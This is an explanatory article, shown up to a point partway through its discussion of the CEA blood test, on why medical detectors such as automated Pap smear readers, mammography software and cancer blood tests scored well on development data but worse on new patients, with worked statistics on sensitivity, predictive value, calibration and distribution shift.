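# Medical detectors that worked on their development data and failed on new patients

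## How a detector is built, tested and used in screening

A medical detector is a machine, laboratory test or computer program that uses a measurement from a patient (a smear of cells, a blood sample, an X-ray, a photograph of the skin or the retina) to indicate whether a disease is present. Engineers and physicians have built them since the late 1950s, starting with machines to read Pap smears, the cell samples that doctors take from the cervix to look for early signs of cancer. Detectors have usually been intended for screening, which means testing people without known disease, most of whom are healthy.

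Over those decades, detectors have repeatedly scored well on their development data, the cases used to design, train and tune them, and then worse on new patients, at another hospital or across a whole screening population. This has happened with Pap smear readers, blood tests for cancer, mammography software, pneumonia detectors, COVID-19 detectors, diabetic eye screening and skin cancer classifiers. It has not happened to every detector in those fields, and some later held up in prospective studies, where researchers finalize the detector and the analysis before enrolling patients as they arrive.

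### From labelled cases to the clinic

The makers of a program that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, begin by collecting mammograms from women already known to have had cancer or not. The method used to determine this is called the reference standard. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested a commercial program on 257,671 Danish screening mammograms. It counted a cancer as confirmed once laboratory examination of tissue had proved it, and a woman as healthy if no cancer was found within 24 months.

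Labels for other diseases are less certain. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained their detector on chest X-rays, most of which were labelled by software that searched the radiologists' written reports. Radiologists also disagree with each other about pneumonia. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an exercise in which seven experts labelled 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on 52.

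The developers next need a rule for turning an image into a score. For older machines, engineers wrote the rule by hand, for instance by setting a size above which a cell nucleus counted as suspicious. Most newer programs are neural networks, which contain a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure feeds in labelled images and changes these values a little at a time until diseased cases tend to score higher than healthy ones.

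Developers do not train on everything they have. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from their two training hospital systems into a training group, 10% into a group for tuning the settings and 20% into a test group that the network never met during training. They divided the data by patient and not by image, which matters because one of the collections held 112,120 X-rays from only 30,805 people. Had the same person's X-rays fallen on both sides of the split, the test would have been partly a test of memory. (Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning group the "validation" set. In medicine validation means the testing itself, and the clash has confused many readers of this literature.)

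The finished program gives scores, and somebody has to decide which scores require action. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how one commercial product, Transpara, scores mammograms. The software evens out differences in image intensity between manufacturers, runs one set of networks for calcifications and another for soft-tissue lesions, and gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. It then marks every region that scores above a threshold, which is 60 by default but can be changed by the user. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The Danish researchers tried two thresholds, one that matched the average sensitivity of the first radiologist to read each mammogram and one that matched the specificity.

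After that the makers run an internal test on held-out cases from the same sources as the development data. Some go on to external validation, which uses cases from places, times or populations not used in development. Google's mammography program went through external validation in two stages in England. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that on 115,973 stored mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, the program had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The team then ran it on 9,266 cases at 12 working sites, without letting its output affect anyone's care. These cases differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold had to be reset.

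### What each measure hides

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the detector flags. A detector that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity. Measured sensitivity also depends on how thoroughly researchers look for the disease afterwards. First readers had a sensitivity of 63.7% in the Danish study and 43.7% in the English one, but the Danish researchers waited 24 months for missed cancers to come to light and the English team waited 39. A longer wait turns up more misses, including some tumours that nobody could have seen on the original image, so these figures alone don't show that English radiologists are that much worse. Sensitivity also doesn't measure how advanced the detected disease was, and a test set of unusually clear cases inflates it, an error called spectrum bias.

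Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the detector clears. A detector with high specificity can still raise many false alarms when it screens thousands of healthy people. Sensitivity and specificity are less stable for imaging software than *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* suggests when it repeats the usual teaching that they are generally stable for a given test. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a detector whose sensitivity hardly changed (85% and 86%) when researchers tried it on an older group of trauma patients, while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%.

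Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It is the figure a worried patient wants, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested people who are diseased:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its makers tested it on an enriched set, which has far more disease than the population they intend to screen. Half the cases in this set have cancer. A screening programme then uses the detector on 10,000 people, of whom 50 have cancer. It finds 45 of the 50 cancers and wrongly flags 995 of the 9,950 people without cancer.

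| 10,000 people tested | Diseased | Found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched set, specificity 90% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| Screening, specificity 90% | 50 | 45 | 995 | about 4% |
| Screening, specificity 98% | 50 | 45 | 199 | about 18% |

The detector is the same in the first and second rows. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* puts the specificity needed for most cancer screening at around 98% or more, and the last row shows why.

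Radiologists also have a low positive predictive value in screening, because few of the people screened have cancer. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2017) covers 1,682,504 American mammograms read by 359 radiologists. Their sensitivity was 86.9%, their specificity 88.9%, and they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screens, with a positive predictive value of 4.4%. So a value of 4% in screening does not by itself mean that a detector has failed, even if its value on the enriched set was 90%.

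A screening programme can choose a different balance between recalls and missed cancers. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition* reports that Dutch screening recalled 21.4 women and found 6.34 cancers per 1,000 screens in 2011. Roughly three in ten recalled women therefore had cancer. The American radiologists flagged 116 per 1,000. The Dutch programme's sensitivity was lower, at 74.4%, but the comparison is rough because the two countries' figures come from different populations and registries.

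The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would be unacceptable in screening, a detector with a good AUC may still perform poorly at the threshold a clinic uses. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, point out that researchers label a model "good" or "excellent" when its AUC reaches 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and that these labels may tempt people to re-analyse their data until they reach one of those values.

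AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a doctor who reads the score as a risk would be misled. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the disease occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe an external validation on 2 million British patients that compared two models for predicting ten-year risk of heart disease. Their AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

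A perfectly calibrated program can still be useless. If a program gave each of the 10,000 people in the example above a risk of 0.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help distinguish people who have the disease from people who don't.

### Why the score falls on new cases

One cause is overfitting. Any finite collection of cases contains chance patterns (the tumours in the training images might lie more often on the left, for example), and a flexible program trained on too little data will learn them along with the real signs of disease. These patterns don't hold in new patients, so the program ranks people by risk less accurately, and its risk estimates are too extreme, too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

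A held-out internal test reveals when a detector has learned accidents of its training cases, because those accidents do not recur in other patients. The test works only while its cases play no part in development. If developers adjust the detector in response to the result and test it again on the same cases, those cases have become development data.

Another cause is that researchers choose a cut-off using the same cases on which they then measure accuracy. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, studied this effect with questionnaires, where it is easy to isolate. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, about 10% of them with major depression, then drew thousands of simulated studies from the pool and chose the cut-off that looked best in each. The resulting accuracy estimates were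 too high, though sensitivity was overstated less in larger simulated studies.

The same paper also cites an earlier exercise of this kind on a postnatal depression scale. With 100 participants per study, the "best" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity was overestimated by 7 percentage points on average. With 1,000 participants, the overestimate was 1 point. Small studies are prone to these errors because, at a prevalence of 10%, a study of 100 people includes only about ten with the disease. Each of them accounts for about ten percentage points of sensitivity, and choosing the best-performing cut-off favours one that happens to fit their scores.

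An internal test exposes the problem if developers fix the threshold before scoring the held-out cases, but often they do not. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold on each test set to reach 95% sensitivity, which is a reasonable way to imitate screening. However, this makes the sensitivity an assumption of the analysis rather than a finding, and a clinic cannot set its threshold the same way because it has no labelled test set of future patients.

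Distribution shift is any difference between the development cases and the cases a detector is later used on. It is harder to detect from the development data alone. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) attribute it to differences between patient populations, differences in how people measure things, and change over time. In one ovarian tumour study they describe, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres.

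A model's predictions can become much less accurate through the passage of time alone. EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, was tested in a British and Irish study that ran from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC did not decline steadily, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

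An internal test cannot detect this kind of shift, because a random split draws the development and held-out patients from the same source. Both groups went to the same hospitals, were scanned on the same machines, and were labeled in the same way. If the program relies on a shortcut, a feature that is associated with the disease in the development data but is not a sign of it, the shortcut will work on the held-out patients too.

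*Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* gives unusually clear figures for a detector that looks for abnormalities in pictures from a swallowed camera. The detector's threshold was 0.5 throughout.

| Images | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 80,000 | 97.3% | 98.8% | 0.998 |
| Internal test | 80,000 | 97.2% | 98.7% | 0.998 |
| External test | 256,591 | 89.7% | 76.0% | 0.922 |

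Some difference between the two collections of images must explain the last row, because the internal test had already allowed for overfitting and the threshold stayed the same. False alarms among normal images rose from about 13 to about 240 per 1,000, while the AUC stayed at a level that many papers would still call excellent.

External validation can reveal a drop in performance, but one good result does not show that a detector will work at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external study "only a snapshot". A score can also drop without any flaw in the detector, because patients who are more alike are harder for any model to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 on outside data, with about a third of the drop due to the new patients being more alike.

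### The choice of cases

The seven cases that follow are all well-documented failures. They are known because somebody ran a further test, got a bad result and published it, so they cannot show how often detectors fail.

Reviews of imaging software come closest to showing how often detectors do worse on new patients. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Of these, 70 did worse on external data, 42 lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 lost at least 0.10. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review that could compare the two scores in 77 studies, found an average fall of 6%, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Some decline is normal and a collapse is much less common, at least among detectors tested on both kinds of data.

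*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies had any external validation, and suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more likely to seek it. Detectors on the market are not much better documented. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that about half of the FDA-approved devices had clinical performance studies at the time of approval, and that only 2% of those studies involved randomised trials. These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

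The seven detectors also differ in where they failed. Some fell short in routine screening, where patients faced further tests after a false alarm or were falsely reassured after a miss. Others failed only in external validation, on stored images or samples, so their performance in a clinic can only be inferred.

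## Automated Pap smear readers, from the Cytoanalyzer to the MAVARIC trial

A laboratory technician examines a Pap smear on a glass slide under a microscope, looking for cells that are turning cancerous. The nuclei of these cells are larger than normal and irregular in shape. If the technician finds them early enough, a doctor can remove the affected tissue before a cancer forms.

The hard part of reading a Pap smear is finding the abnormal cells. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014) estimates that a slide holds a few hundred thousand cells, spread over about 1,000 fields of view at low magnification. A technician examines them in five to ten minutes. Most slides contain no abnormal cells, and those that do may contain very few. The co-inventor of one reading machine put the number at "as few as 10 bad cells out of 300,000" in the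 1990 Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*.

Engineers therefore first aimed for a machine that would pick out the clearly normal slides and leave the rest to technicians. Such a machine can raise many false alarms and still save work, but it must almost never clear an abnormal slide, because nobody will look at that slide again.

### The Cytoanalyzer and its two trials

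The Airborne Instruments Laboratory of Mineola, New York, built the first automated Pap smear reader, the Cytoanalyzer. George Papanicolaou, after whom the smear is named, was a consultant. *Cytoanalyzer*, a note in *Public Health Reports*, reports that the National Cancer Institute installed one at the University of Tennessee in Memphis for testing. Technicians were scarce, and hopes for the machine were high. The Institute was already setting up four centres to try cell tests on other organs, including the lung, stomach and prostate, and the note predicted that the machine would later be used for these tests too.

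The Cytoanalyzer's design was based on measurements of a large number of smears. Bostrom, Sawyer and Tolles (1959), in *Instrumentation for Automatically Prescreening Cytological Smears*, reported that positive smears usually had a small number of cells with abnormally large, darkly stained nuclei. The machine therefore measured each nucleus's size and the amount of light it absorbed. Each nucleus can be plotted as a point on a graph of size against absorption. The designers marked some zones of this graph as "normal" and others as "abnormal"; the machine did not learn anything from labelled cases. Its circuits counted the points in each zone for about 10,000 cells per smear, and it scored the smear by its share of abnormal cells.

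In a preliminary test on about 1,000 smears, the Cytoanalyzer correctly identified 65% of those from premenopausal women and 35% of those from postmenopausal women. The engineers thought this very promising, and a clinical trial followed in 1958–59.

Courtney, Hilberg and colleagues (1960), in *Field Trial of the Cytoanalyzer*, ran 1,184 specially prepared smears through the machine, 21 of them from women with cervical cancer. They then needed a cut-off, and chose the lowest score that any of the 21 positive smears had received. Of the negative smears, 425 (36.6%) scored below it, so technicians could have skipped them without missing a cancer. Courtney and colleagues called the results encouraging. (The 36.6% has since led a life of its own. *A screening assistance system for cervical cytology of squamous cell atypia* gives it as the machine's accuracy, which it never was.)

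The trial of 1959–60 was nearly ten times as large, with 11,136 smears, of which 58 were positive. Spencer and Bostrom (1962), in *Performance of the Cytoanalyzer in Recent Clinical Trials*, reported that if the machine had again cleared 36.6% of smears, it would have cleared six of the 58 positives (10.3%). They judged this inadequate for practical use, although Bostrom had helped to design the machine.

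### Clumps of white blood cells

Spencer and Bostrom also found that a smear's score rose with its proportion of white blood cells, which gather wherever there is infection or inflammation and are common in women without cancer. Smears with more white cells had more and larger clumps of nuclei, and these clumps produced most of the entries in the "abnormal" zones. Typical abnormal nuclei consistently failed to register there, and typical normal nuclei failed to register as normal. Spencer and Bostrom attributed this to how the designers had drawn the zones.

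The Cytoanalyzer's low resolution probably hurt its performance. According to Bengtsson and Malm, it resolved details down to 5 micrometres, and a nucleus is about 10 micrometres across. Preliminary experiments had shown that this was enough to distinguish large nuclei from small ones when they lay apart, but it provided very little detail for distinguishing one large nucleus from a heap of several small ones. The machine also measured only a fraction of the cells on each slide. If a slide had 10 abnormal cells spread evenly among 300,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain a third of an abnormal cell on average.

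Even so, the scores did carry some information. Clearing 36.6% of smears at random would have missed about 21 of the 58 positives, but the machine missed six. If abnormal nuclei were not registering properly, something else on the positive slides must have raised their scores. Perhaps women with cancer tended to have more white cells on their smears, though the published figures don't settle this. The white cells would then be a shortcut introduced by the hand-drawn zones rather than by training.

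Later accounts of the failure are less precise. Bengtsson and Malm write that the machine found every sample suspicious, even normal ones, because clumps of blood cells, mucus and overlapping cells were the same size as cancer cells. This fits what Spencer and Bostrom saw for single objects, but it can't be quite right for whole smears, because the machine ranked those well enough in the trials to clear a third of them. Eurocytology's *Introduction to automation*, a teaching page, puts the development cost at more than $5 million and attributes the failure to a lack of computing power. More computing power might have separated the clumps, but it would not have corrected zones that were in the wrong place.

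### What 21 positive smears could establish

The way Courtney and colleagues chose the cut-off is a simpler reason than white cells to expect a worse result in 1959–60. They set it at the lowest score among the 21 positives in 1958–59, which guaranteed perfect sensitivity on those 21. A machine that gave random scores would also have had perfect sensitivity with a cut-off chosen this way.

Suppose the positive smears of 1959–60 had the same kinds of disease and the same spread of scores as the earlier ones. If any one of them were added to the original 21, each of the 22 smears would be equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one would have a 1 in 22 chance (4.5%) of falling below the cut-off. Among 58 new positives, that gives an average of 2.6 misses.

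The trial had six. To see how surprising that is, line up all 79 positive smears from both trials in order of score. Six or more of the new ones fall below the cut-off only if the six lowest in the line are all new. The lowest is new with a probability of 58 in 79, the next with a probability of 57 in 78, and so on:

(58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54 × 53) ÷ (79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75 × 74) ≈ 0.146

Even if nothing had changed between the trials, the chance of six or more misses would have been about 15%. The chance of no misses was only 27% (21 in 79).

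The 58 smears all face the same cut-off, so the misses are not independent. If the lowest of the original 21 happened to score rather high, every new positive is more likely to be missed. Treating the smears as independent, each with a 1 in 22 chance of being missed, would put the probability of six or more misses too low, at about 5%, and make a change of population look much more likely.

The calculation is approximate because Spencer and Bostrom matched the share of smears cleared, which need not correspond to the same score as before. If smears in 1959–60 had more white cells overall, for instance, the same share would have corresponded to a higher score. The small number of positives could explain much of the drop, but the population may also have changed, since 1.8% of the smears were positive in 1958–59 and 0.5% a year later.

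An unlucky choice of cut-off does not explain the machine's failure. A lower cut-off would have missed fewer cancers but cleared fewer smears, and the scores would still have depended on how many white cells a woman had.

### PAPNET and its in-house record

False alarms also hampered the machines that followed the Cytoanalyzer. According to Bengtsson and Malm, a British device of the late 1960s that measured only the size of nuclei failed for the same reason. In *False alarms in a slit-scan flow system* (1979), Wheeless, Cambier and colleagues traced the causes of false alarms in 23 normal specimens and called them the greatest remaining obstacle to an automatic prescreener. By the mid-1980s several prototypes were classifying smears about as accurately as technicians, but their microscopes and computers made them too expensive to sell.

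PAPNET, from Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, relied on a person to rule out false alarms. The machine scanned a slide, a neural network ranked the suspicious objects on it, and a monitor displayed pictures of the 64 most suspicious (128 in a later version). A technician looked through them and decided whether the slide needed a full examination. The technician could quickly dismiss a clump of white cells that would have spoiled a Cytoanalyzer score.

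In 1990 the Los Angeles Times reported the company's claim that PAPNET had never missed a smear containing cancerous cells in in-house tests, and added that academic studies to confirm this were years away. The claim did not include the number of cancerous smears tested, which matters because a perfect score on a small sample, such as the Cytoanalyzer's 21 out of 21, is weak evidence. Laboratories were still keen to buy PAPNET. Inspectors had recently closed or disqualified several laboratories for misreading smears, including one with an error rate of 21%.

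The most favourable studies used archived slides. In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, Koss, Sherman and colleagues collected 487 smears that ten laboratories had passed as normal, from 228 women whose biopsies showed invasive cancer or high-grade precancerous changes. With PAPNET they found abnormal cells that the laboratories had overlooked in 72 of the women (31.6%), or in 44 (19.3%) excluding the debatable categories of "atypical" cells. These women all had serious disease, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary screening. For comparison, Koss and colleagues also ran 9,666 ordinary negative smears through the machine and found precancerous changes in 127.

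Two groups then tried PAPNET as a second check on routine screening. Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt used it for most of 1995 in a large Sydney laboratory, which had to send its slides to Hong Kong for scanning (*Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, 1996). O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues used it on smears from US Air Force clinics (*PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, 1998).

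| Study | Smears already passed as normal | Precancerous changes found with PAPNET |
|---|---|---|
| Koss and colleagues, comparison smears | 9,666 | 127 (1.3%) |
| Farnsworth and colleagues | 54,658 | 234 (0.4%) |
| O'Leary and colleagues | 5,478 | 0 |

The laboratories probably differed in how much they had originally missed, which would explain some of the spread. The Sydney figures are the most useful because they come from large-scale routine work. PAPNET increased the number of smears found to be abnormal, including those with atypical cells, by 7%. Its maker claimed increases of up to 30%. Most of the additional findings were low-grade changes, which often need only monitoring, but biopsies confirmed high-grade disease in 22 women whose smears the technicians had passed.

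However, any second look at 54,658 smears would have found some abnormalities missed the first time, and Farnsworth and colleagues had no comparison group in which people did the rechecking. In the Air Force study, PAPNET sent 1,614 slides (29%) back for microscope review. Six of them received a new diagnosis of atypical cells, at a cost of between $5,825 and $33,781 per diagnosis, and one of those six women had a low-grade lesion at follow-up.

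PAPNET did better as a replacement for the ordinary first reading. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet, 1999) compared it with conventional screening on 21,700 smears in a British trial. Sensitivity was 82% with PAPNET and 83% without, and the average time per smear fell from 10.4 minutes to 3.9. The specificities, 77% with PAPNET and 42% with conventional screening, don't apply to a screening population, because they come from an expert review of 2,906 abnormal smears and only 298 negative ones, which left out nearly all the easy negatives.

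*PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* (French, 2004) summarises a randomised crossover trial in which 21,747 smears were read both with PAPNET and manually, in random order. PAPNET gave four more true positives and two more false positives than manual reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. French advised choosing between the two methods on cost.

PAPNET cost $30 to $40 a smear, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*, while its main rival cost $8 to $12. In 1990 PAPNET's maker had planned to charge $5. After the British trial, Kmietowicz (1999) wrote in *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* that laboratories in the United Kingdom could have the system by the end of the year. By 2011 it was no longer on sale. In routine use PAPNET read smears about as well as technicians did. This was well short of what its maker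 had promised, but PAPNET did not fail badly on new patients as the Cytoanalyzer had.

### AutoPap and the request for prospective data

The rival system, AutoPap, from NeoPath of Bellevue, Washington, revived the Cytoanalyzer's original purpose of clearing some slides without human reading. It photographed each slide at low resolution, then photographed the most interesting areas again at high resolution. Its classifiers used up to 68 measurements.

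The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AutoPap in September 1995 for rechecking slides that technicians had already read. A year later NeoPath sought approval to use it for the first reading, but the agency's advisory panel recommended against it. The panel wanted prospective studies that compared the machine with technicians under normal working conditions.

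NeoPath then ran a study. Citeline's *In Brief* gives its size as about 31,500 slides, while Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives it as more than 25,000, from five laboratories. The company said that AutoPap had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than current practice. The panel voted 8–0 for approval, with conditions. In May 1998, nearly 40 years after the Cytoanalyzer trials, the FDA approved the system to clear smears by itself.

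The studies behind such products varied greatly in what they could prove. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tabulates about twenty of them. In one, supported by AutoPap's later owner TriPath, researchers had seeded a set of 1,275 slides with known abnormal ones. AutoPap's sensitivity for high-grade changes was 98.4%, against 91.1% for manual reading. In a later prospective study of 12,313 slides with the same family of machines, the figures were 85.3% and 65.7%. The machine did better both times, but both methods did much worse outside the seeded set. Since manual reading had not changed, the choice of slides and the way each study settled the true diagnosis must explain much of the drop.

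Other studies changed both the slide preparation and the reading method. During the 1990s companies had introduced liquid-based cytology, in which the laboratory rinses the cells into a preserving fluid, then filters or concentrates them and lays them on the slide in a thin, even layer. Several trials compared machine reading of these slides with manual reading of conventional smears, and their reports credited the machine with the result. One trial in the table had three arms and so could separate the two effects, and on its numbers the improvement came from the slides. On 11,416 split samples, there were 28 false negatives with manually read conventional smears, 14 with machine-assisted reading of liquid-based slides, and 9 when technicians read the liquid-based slides unaided.

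### The MAVARIC trial

Between 2006 and 2009, Kitchener and colleagues in Manchester ran the first large randomised comparison of manual and automated reading with biopsy-proven disease as the main outcome. They called the trial Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology (MAVARIC). It included samples from 72,837 women, all on liquid-based slides, and tested two machines. FocalPoint, AutoPap's successor, directs the technician to 10 fields of view on each slide, and the ThinPrep Imaging System directs them to 22. If any field looks abnormal, the technician examines the whole slide.

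One third of the slides had manual reading only. The other 48,271 had both a manual and an automation-assisted reading, and the staff did not know which slides were in which group. The worse of the two results decided a woman's care, so no patient was worse off for taking part. Women with seriously abnormal cells, or with mildly abnormal cells and a positive test for human papillomavirus (HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer), had a close examination of the cervix and, if needed, a biopsy. The main outcome was precancerous change serious enough to treat, or worse. Doctors found it in 707 of the women whose slides had both readings.

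| Women with treatable disease | Automation-assisted reading positive | Automation-assisted reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Manual reading found 660 cases and automation-assisted reading found 608, a ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The trial could measure only this ratio, not the share of all cases that each method found, because most women whose slides looked normal by both methods had no further examination. If manual reading finds 79% of cases, as the investigators assumed, automation-assisted reading finds 6.3 percentage points fewer. Specificity was slightly higher with automation-assisted reading, at 97.3% against 96.8%.

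Automated reading raised fewer false alarms than manual reading but missed more lesions. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that manual reading would have sent about 250 more women for examination and found 47 more cases among them. They thought these examinations worthwhile because nearly one in five would have found a case, a yield similar to that among other women the programme already refers.

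In most of the missed cases, the machine had directed the technician to a field containing abnormal cells, and the technician had passed over them. An evaluation that tested only whether the software found the abnormal cells would have counted these cases as successes. Staff also told the investigators that the assisted work was more monotonous and that they preferred reading slides manually. They read 60% to 80% more slides a day with automation, but once equipment was included, the cost per case found was almost the same, at £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without. The report advised against introducing automated reading.

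FocalPoint performed much better at its other function, marking up to a quarter of slides as needing no further review, which the Cytoanalyzer could not do.

| | Share of slides cleared | Share of diseased cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Cytoanalyzer, 1959–60 | 36.6% | 10.3% (6 of 58) |
| FocalPoint in MAVARIC | 22% | 3.1% (10 cases) |

The two trials defined disease differently, and a machine that clears fewer slides will miss fewer cases. Even allowing for that, FocalPoint did about twice as well. Among routine screening samples, which exclude women being followed up for earlier abnormalities, it would have missed fewer than 1% of cases. Kitchener and colleagues thought the slide-clearing function deserved further consideration, even without the rest of the system.

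### Automated reading since then

Both machines from the Manchester trial stayed in use elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, a 2022 review, still describes the ThinPrep Imaging System and FocalPoint as the commercial systems for screening cervical cells. The FDA approved the ThinPrep system for "assisting" in primary screening, based on a clinical study of 9,550 patients, according to Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*.

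Cleaner slides did much to make these systems acceptable. Spencer and Bostrom complained in 1962 about how the smears in their trials were prepared, and *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* attributes the troubles of early machines up to 1990 to thick, unevenly dried smears. Liquid-based preparation thins out the clumps before scanning. Bengtsson and Malm estimate that it costs at least $10 a slide, against $1 or $2 for a conventional smear, but it also helps human readers, so laboratories had a reason to pay for it whether or not they bought a machine. In England, the share of samples too poor to read fell from 9% to 2.9% as the screening programme adopted liquid-based preparation.

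Later systems also have a narrower role than the Cytoanalyzer, whose score was meant to determine whether anyone looked at a smear. They mostly choose where a technician looks and leave the diagnosis to people. *Computational Cytology* (Lew, Wilbur and Pantanowitz, 2020) adds some commercial conditions: laboratories had more smears than they could read, the FDA had to approve the device, insurers had to pay for it, and it had to fit into the working day. Some companies that met the technical challenge still failed because of these other conditions.

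Bengtsson and Malm concluded in 2014 that automated reading had done little to reduce the cost of screening. By then HPV testing was an alternative to the smear. Kitchener and colleagues had pointed out in 2011 that an HPV test is more sensitive than reading cells and might allow longer intervals between screens, and they expected the case for using it first to grow as vaccinated girls reached screening age. If laboratories tested for HPV first, they would examine cells only from women who tested positive, which would leave far fewer slides to read.

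## Blood tests for cancer that failed outside their first studies

Two blood tests for cancer did far worse in later studies than in their first ones, even though they measure substances in a sample and so avoid the clumps, mucus and overlapping cells that make Pap smears hard to read. The older test, from 1969, measures a single protein, carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), and its developers hoped it would reveal bowel cancer. The newer one, from 2002, searched thousands of measurements for a pattern that would reveal ovarian cancer.

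### CEA and the 1969 study

Phil Gold and his colleagues in Montreal had found CEA in cancers of the digestive tract and in the fetal gut during the first two trimesters. The cancers seemed to have resumed making a fetal protein. If they also released it into the blood, a blood test could detect the cancer without a bowel examination.

*The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System* (Thomson, Krupey and colleagues, 1969) described a way to measure as little as 2.5 billionths of a gram of CEA per millilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. In this kind of assay, the laboratory mixes the patient's serum with antibodies that bind CEA, then adds a known amount of radioactive CEA. The patient's CEA has already occupied some of the antibodies, so the more of it there is, the less radioactive CEA they can bind. The laboratory then removes the antibodies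 and whatever they have bound, and counts the radioactivity left behind.

The Montreal group tested the blood of about 200 people for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA). They detected it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and it disappeared from the blood once surgeons had removed the whole tumour. They did not detect it in healthy people, or in patients with benign or malignant diseases of other organs. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown summarise these results in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (1972).

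The sensitivity was 97%, with no false alarms in the groups listed. Because only 36 patients had bowel cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 85% to almost 100%. All 36 had already been diagnosed, so the study did not test screening.

### Inflamed bowels and early cancers

LeBel and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic first repeated the assay with Gold's reagents and method, but technical problems left only 60% of their samples usable. They then modified the procedure, obtained an antiserum from Gold that bound more strongly, and tested another 154 cases.

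| Group | Positive with the original assay | Positive with the modified assay |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the colon or rectum | 65% | 82% (46 of 56) |
| Transmural colitis or ileitis (inflammation through the whole bowel wall) | 70% | 78% (14 of 18) |
| Colitis of the bowel lining | 33% | 75% (6 of 8) |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 33% | 67% (8 of 12) |
| Healthy people | 1 of 43 | 2 of 14 |

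The modified assay found more cancers, but it was also positive in more patients with inflammation. A higher threshold would not have solved this, because CEA levels did not separate patients with cancer from those with inflammation. The assay was positive in both patients with diabetes, both with rheumatoid arthritis and both with chronic kidney disease. These numbers are tiny, but LeBel and colleagues pointed out that such illnesses are common at the ages when cancer is common.

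Poor technique in the Cleveland laboratory does not seem to explain its false positives, because Gold's laboratory in Montreal evidently got them too when the patients were ill enough. In a small comparison, the two laboratories independently tested 21 of the same samples, seven of them from patients with colitis, ileitis or lupus and no sign of cancer. Gold's laboratory found CEA in all seven. Cleveland found it in six and excluded the other for technical reasons.

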